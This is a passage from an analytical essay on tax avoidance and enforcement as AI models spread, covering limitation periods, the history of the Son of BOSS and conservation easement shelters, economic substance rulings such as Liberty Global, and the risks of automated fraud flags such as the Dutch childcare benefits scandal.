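Section 6501 of the tax code normally gives the IRS three years from filing to assess more tax. The IRS has six years if the return leaves out income worth more than 25% of the income it reports. Fraudulent returns have no time limit, so a planner who invents a business purpose can lose the protection of a time limit. If a taxpayer fails to disclose a listed transaction, the assessment period stays open until one year after the taxpayer or an adviser gives the IRS the required information.

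Suppose a planner with T's figures uses a new structure, which the IRS has not listed, in June 2026.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| June 2026 | The planner carries out the steps |
| April 2027 | The planner files the 2026 return |
| April 2029 | The IRS becomes reluctant to open an examination, with 12 months left |
| April 2030 | The ordinary three-year period ends |
| April 2033 | The six-year period ends, if the return left out enough income |

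If the IRS lists the structure in 2029, the planner has 90 days to disclose it or the 2026 return stays open. Listing it in 2031 would be too late for that return, unless a longer period applies. The IRS may have six years if the structure leaves income out of the return. Mr Jones's hotel scheme eliminates a gain by inflating basis, which has been treated as leaving out income since the code changed in 2015. T probably left nothing out, because it reported its $50m gain in full and then set a loss against it.

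While a return is open, the IRS can run each new model over it. Suppose the models of 2027, 2028 and 2029 have a 10%, 20% and 40% chance of spotting the structure, and the IRS examines whatever they spot. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one model spots the structure is about 57%, and the planner's expected value falls from $8.38m in the base case to $3.14m. If each model instead spots everything the previous one did plus some more, the combined chance is 40% and the expected value is $5.02m. If the return stays open for six years, the chances are independent and the models don't improve after 2029, the combined chance reaches 91% and the expected value is about minus $0.65m.

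The planner's lawyers will also have the later models when they argue the case, so the enforcer's advantage is mostly in finding the structure and comparing it with the full record, and less in the argument. Delay also hurts honest taxpayers, who may have to explain a 2026 decision after the people who made it have left.

Once the period for issuing a notice ends, the quality of the enforcer's model makes no difference. National Law Review's *Clock Beats Commissioner* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the IRS conceded a partnership's entire $48.3m deduction for 2018 and dropped all penalties, solely because it had issued its notice too late.

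### Two mass-marketed shelters

The history of Son of BOSS shows how long each stage can take. In the central step, as Mondaq (2004) describes it, an investor bought one option, sold another and moved both into a partnership. The investor then claimed that the purchased option increased the basis of the partnership share but the obligation under the sold option did not reduce it. If the first option cost $10m and the second brought in $9.9m, the investor had spent a net $0.1m but claimed a basis of $10m, and could later report a loss of about $9.9m.

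Law firms, accounting firms and investment banks sold the Son of Boss shelter in the late 1990s and 2000. The IRS declared it abusive in August 2000 and told promoters to keep lists of investors, according to the IRS's *Strong Response to “Son of Boss” Settlement Initiative*. TIGTA's *Despite the Success Achieved, the Son of Boss Settlement Had Little Impact* (2008) explains that the IRS had great difficulty finding the shelter by screening returns one at a time. The losses passed through partnerships and appeared as capital losses on some returns and as a reduction in sales on others.

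In May 2004 the IRS offered a settlement that required investors to give up all the claimed losses. Those who had not already come forward also had to pay a penalty of 10% or 20%. The IRS withdrew the usual administrative appeal, though investors could still go to court (IRS, 2004). The IRS had estimated the unpaid tax at more than $6bn. More than 1,200 investors qualified for the settlement and paid over $3.7bn, according to the IRS's *Robust Response for Executive Stock Option Initiative*. The $3.7bn includes interest and penalties, which the $6bn estimate does not, so the IRS recovered less than 62% of the tax through the settlement.

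Some investors escaped because of the time limit. Without an extension, the IRS had three years to challenge a return, so its time to challenge a 1999 return filed in April 2000 ran out in April 2003, a year before it offered the settlement. The IRS argued that it had six years because inflating basis counted as leaving out income, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Home Concrete* (2012). Congress changed the rule in 2015, too late for these returns.

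Syndicated conservation easements have taken even longer. Mondaq's *I.R.S. Offers New Settlement For Easement Tax Shelters* explains how they work. A landowner who permanently gives up the right to develop land can deduct the resulting fall in its value as a charitable gift. In the shelter, unrelated investors pool their money in a partnership that acquires undeveloped land, gives up the development rights and deducts far more than the investors paid. If the investors put in $10m and an appraiser values the lost rights at $45m, they save $16.7m in tax at a 37% rate.

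| | Son of BOSS | Syndicated easements |
|---|---|---|
| Period of use | Late 1990s and 2000 | Deals from 2010 onwards fell under the first notice |
| First official notice | August 2000 | December 2016 |
| Settlement offer | May 2004 | 2020 |
| Late disputes | Supreme Court ruling in 2012 on 1999 returns | About 1,100 cases pending in August 2026 |

The government usually wins the easement cases that reach judgment. The Tax Court has allowed an average of 6% of the claimed deduction in recent cases and has generally added a 40% penalty (IRS, 2026). An investor who saved $1m in tax would on average keep $60,000 of it and owe $940,000 plus a penalty of $376,000. Yet taxpayers accepted only 32% of the settlement offers that the IRS made from 2020. Those settlements resolved 405 cases. The IRS announced easier terms in May 2026, but in August it withdrew the programme and set up an office for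 easement cases (Current Federal Tax Developments, *The Evolution of Conservation Easement Enforcement*; Bramwell, 2026, *IRS to Open Office of Conservation Easements*).

Most of these disputes concern the value of land, so they are better evidence about delay than about purpose tests. In both histories, much of the delay came after the IRS had recognised the shelter. A model that linked partnership returns to their owners' returns might have found Son of BOSS investors sooner, and within the three years. It would do less to speed up the easement cases. Around 740 of them were before the Tax Court in May 2026, and if the court resolved 50 a year, it would need nearly 15 years to clear them.

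The Son of BOSS settlement also did little to make investors more compliant. TIGTA found that 27% of those who settled failed to file or pay on time in the next three years, compared with 32% of those who did not settle. The comparison did not cover whether anyone bought another shelter.

### From a flag to a judgment

A model's flag has no legal effect by itself in an American examination. An examiner has to open the case, demand documents and propose a change to the tax, with reasons. The taxpayer can normally ask the IRS's appeals office to reconsider. If that fails, the IRS issues a notice of deficiency, and the taxpayer has 90 days to petition the Tax Court without paying first. The taxpayer can instead pay the tax and sue for a refund, as Liberty Global did.

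The court then looks at the transaction afresh. It generally doesn't ask how the IRS chose the return or what persuaded the examiner, so the model's score doesn't help either side much in court. But the taxpayer usually has to prove the IRS wrong, and the IRS bears the burden of proof only on some issues, such as fraud. A mistaken flag can therefore lead to a case in which an honest company has to prove its purpose. Under the British GAAR, HMRC bears the burden from the start, which gives it more reason to check a model's flag before acting.

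Section 6751(b) of the Internal Revenue Code requires a supervisor to approve most penalties in writing, but it exempts any penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means". The exemption makes sense for a late-filing charge, which depends only on a date and an amount. If it also covered penalties based on a model's judgment of economic substance, the IRS could impose a 40% penalty without any official agreeing to it. No court appears to have decided whether it does.

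### How the standards are doing in court

The IRS has won a run of economic substance cases.

In February 2026 the Tax Court denied a California property developer more than $713m in deductions, according to Mondaq's *No $713 Million Deduction In Partnership Basis-Shifting Transaction*. The court held that the developer had miscalculated the basis and that the restructuring had no economic effect or purpose apart from tax. In September the same court approved penalties on policyholders of a captive insurer, an insurance company that a business sets up to cover its own risks (Lucero, 2026, *Tax Court Approves Penalties On Captive Without Substance*).

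| Case | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Patel*, payments to small captive insurers | Tax Court, November 2025 | IRS won, with a 40% penalty |
| *Otay Project*, the California developer | Tax Court, February 2026 | IRS won, without penalties |
| *Liberty Global*, Project Soy | Tax refund denied on appeal, April 2026 | IRS won |
| Captive insurance policyholders, 2015 returns | Tax Court, September 2026 | IRS won, with penalties |

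The IRS chooses which cases to pursue, so these wins don't mean that a court will agree whenever the IRS alleges a lack of substance. Win rates for GAARs are hard to find and would have the same problem. An authority that used a model to bring many more cases would probably win a smaller share of them, because the added cases would be weaker.

The courts were also judging old transactions. The September ruling came 11 years after the tax year it concerned. Law360's *Tax Court Nixes Trader's $170M Dividend Tax Break* describes another case, in which a trading firm lost over $170m in deductions from 2012 under an anti-abuse rule. At that pace, a court might not rule on a 2026 structure until the late 2030s.

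Liberty Global's case shows how much a planner's own files can matter. According to the Tenth Circuit, the company began work in June 2018 on what its staff and advisers called a "last day of year rule/mismatch". Certain American taxes on a foreign subsidiary's income applied only if the subsidiary had an American shareholder on the last day of the tax year, so the company sold its interest on 28 December. The final plan was the sixteenth version. The company had watched for new regulations, and its advisers had warned that the Treasury had until the end of June 2019 to close the gap retroactively. The district court found that the undisputed evidence supported the company's concession about the first three steps.

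The company argued that some of the steps, such as forming a corporation, were basic business transactions outside the doctrine's scope. The Tenth Circuit treated all four steps as one transaction because they took place over four days and depended on each other. It reasoned that advisers would otherwise protect any scheme by including an ordinary step. A planner's model would find that trick quickly, so this part of the ruling is useful against AI-designed structures.

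The ruling leaves the doctrine's reach unsettled. In August 2026 the court refused to rehear the case, although three of its 12 judges voted to do so. Mondaq's *Court Wins Give IRS Stronger Hand On Economic Substance* points out that the Tax Court generally follows the appeals court to which the taxpayer could appeal. Two companies in different states could therefore take the same steps and face different tests of whether the doctrine is relevant. An enforcer's model would have to account for the taxpayer's location, and a planner could use a model to compare locations before choosing one.

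The *Otay* case is more encouraging for planners, because the developer escaped penalties by relying in good faith on detailed opinions from three firms. That defence doesn't work against the strict-liability penalty, and an opinion from a chatbot would presumably carry less weight than one from a law firm. A taxpayer who relies on opinions may also have to hand them over and lose the confidentiality of related advice.

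### Whose purpose counts when a model designed the structure

Suppose R's directors never think about tax. They use a model to find the investment with the highest return after all costs, and it recommends the share in the ship. The model counted tax as a cost and ranked the share first because of the $4m saving. R can truthfully say that nobody at the company set out to avoid tax.

The test in section 7701(o) depends on the taxpayer's purpose, and a model is not a taxpayer, so a court could look at what the directors knew when they approved the purchase. If the recommendation showed them $0.4m of expected profit and $4m of tax savings, they would have trouble arguing that they hadn't noticed the imbalance. But if only the model's internal calculations contained those figures, the directors' ignorance might be genuine, and a test of their state of mind would reward companies for asking few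 questions.

A court could instead treat the model as it would a human adviser. In *ACM Partnership*, a bank designed the plan and Colgate adopted it, and the planning papers helped show its purpose. Prompts and discarded drafts could provide the same kind of evidence when a model designs the plan. An instruction to "remove this $50m gain" would be damaging, and sixteen saved drafts might be too. Planners will learn to write blander instructions, keep fewer records or have a law firm run the model so they can claim confidentiality.

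Objective tests avoid much of this difficulty because a court can apply them without finding an intention inside a model. The American test also requires a meaningful change in economic position, so T's two trusts fail it regardless of what anyone intended. The British and treaty tests depend on what it is reasonable to conclude from the circumstances. Under South Africa's GAAR, a court presumes that an avoidance arrangement had tax as its main purpose unless the taxpayer proves otherwise on a reasonable view of the facts.

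They don't settle every case, because R's purchase does change its position. The examiner must still decide whether R would have bought the ship without the tax saving, and a model could make purpose easier to prove. An examiner could give the same model the same instructions and investments, set the tax benefit to zero and run it 100 times. If the model still chose the ship in 90 runs, R would have decent evidence of a commercial reason. If it chose the ship in three, the tax saving probably drove the recommendation. The examiner would need R's original prompts and the same version of the model, and R might have neither after seven years. Tax authorities could require large companies to keep both, much as companies must keep accounts.

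*Regulating Tax Avoidance Driven by AI Neural Networks* calls for an "all of government" approach. That could help establish an investment's purpose, since a company might describe the same investment differently to its securities regulator, its bank supervisor and the tax office.

### When the flag becomes the punishment

A large company can make the IRS prove, or at least defend, its case before a judge. Many people can't afford to, and an authority that applies a broad standard to millions of them can do serious harm before any court gets involved.

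The worst known example comes from the Netherlands, where the tax authority also paid childcare benefits. A machine-learning system scored claims for fraud risk, using nationality as one input. The authority treated at least 11,000 parents who were not Dutch as fraudsters, according to Daly (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Rule of Law and Public Administration*. Officials used the scores to choose whom to investigate, and the system may have learned from their choices to give nationality more weight. The authority also rejected claims from parents who used a childminding agency it suspected, although up to a fifth of those parents may have been entirely innocent. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

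These parents were claiming benefits, not designing tax structures, and the harm came partly from harsh rules that made families repay everything over small errors. But the case is strong evidence that involving officials is not enough. Officials who act on the score without testing it can make the model's next errors worse.

A Dutch court in The Hague had already ruled in February 2020 against a related system, SyRI, which combined records from several public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life because people could not find out or check how the system reached its results. An enforcer that hopes to deter planners by hiding its selection criteria could face a similar ruling. The judgment protects individuals more clearly than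 multinationals, which have a weaker privacy objection to having their contracts examined.

Daly accepts these dangers but argues that AI can also serve the rule of law. An authority could send each taxpayer a letter explaining what the law requires, which facts raised suspicion and what would have changed the result. The explanation would be a reconstruction, since nobody can know exactly why such a model produced a score. Daly replies that courts have the same problem with human officials, who may hide their real motives or not know them.

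A letter explaining what would have changed the result is fair to people who made an honest mistake, but planners can also learn from it how to get the next file approved. The authority could limit that damage by giving full legal reasons once it proposes to deny a benefit, and saying less about why it opened the file.

Daly also thinks AI can help people learn the law before they act and can narrow the gap between the tax they owe and the tax they pay. A Spanish chatbot for value added tax queries reduced email traffic by 90%. In Britain, the tax gap fell from 7.5% in 2005–06 to 4.7% in 2018–19, a period in which HMRC introduced its Connect system. Neither figure shows that a model can apply a purpose test, and many other things could have narrowed the gap.

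A third part of the argument conflicts with the enforcer's advantage of judging later. Daly suggests that if AI lets authorities open and close audits quickly, legislators could shorten the period in which they may look back. Honest taxpayers would get certainty sooner. But in the earlier example, a period that ended after the 2027 model had run would return the planner's expected value to $8.38m. Legislators could compromise by shortening the period only for taxpayers who disclosed the structure in full.

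National laws already differ on what consequences a flag can have. Germany lets its tax authorities use automated risk systems, but requires them to examine some returns at random, have officials review the flagged cases and check regularly that the system works. In Poland, a high risk score for value added tax fraud could get a company's bank account frozen for 72 hours, and the authorities could extend this to three months. A legitimate business might not survive that long without its money. Daly proposes that a score have no consequences until a person has checked it.

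### What false accusations cost the enforcer

An accusation can extract money from someone who owes nothing. Suppose the seller never made R a promise, and R is entitled to its $4m deduction but has only an 80% chance of convincing a court. Going to court would cost $0.5m, and losing would mean repaying $4m plus a 40% penalty. The expected cost of fighting is

0.2 × 1.4 × $4m + $0.5m = $1.62m

R would therefore be better off accepting any settlement below $1.62m, which is about 40% of a saving that the law allowed. The IRS would record the settlement as recovered revenue, but it would not improve enforcement of the law.

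The problem can be worse with small taxpayers. The more accurate detector in the earlier example flagged 450 abusive returns and about 498 legitimate ones. Suppose the authority denied the tax benefit to all of them, with $20,000 at stake on each return and an appeal costing $30,000. Nobody would have a financial reason to appeal. The authority would collect about $19m, more than half of it from people who had done nothing wrong, and its record would look almost perfect because no court had overturned a decision.

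Business groups made a version of this objection in Liberty Global's case. Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* reports their argument that the ruling gives the IRS "a blank check" to challenge routine transactions that comply with the code. The National Taxpayers Union's *Tenth Circuit Liberty Global Decision Unfortunately Supports Broad Interpretation* adds that people consider tax when they buy a home or start a small business. The fear seems exaggerated for a ruling about a $2.4bn gain and three steps that the company admitted had no substance. It becomes more serious if the IRS can use a model to allege a lack of substance on a million returns at almost no cost, because until now a shortage of examiners has kept such allegations rare.

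The separate relevance test in *Patel* would give some protection, because an examiner would have to show that courts had applied the doctrine to similar transactions before comparing profits with tax savings. This would spare many ordinary choices, but it would also help a planner whose structure was unlike any in the old cases. Requiring the authority to pay a successful taxpayer's legal costs would protect honest taxpayers without favouring new structures. If the IRS had to refund R's $0.5m in legal costs if R won, R's expected cost of fighting would fall from $1.62m to $1.22m, and each weak accusation would cost the IRS money.

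Even then, R would face a substantial risk for doing what Congress encouraged. If R expects a model to flag the purchase, it may not buy the ship, and the lost investment will not appear in audit statistics or court records.
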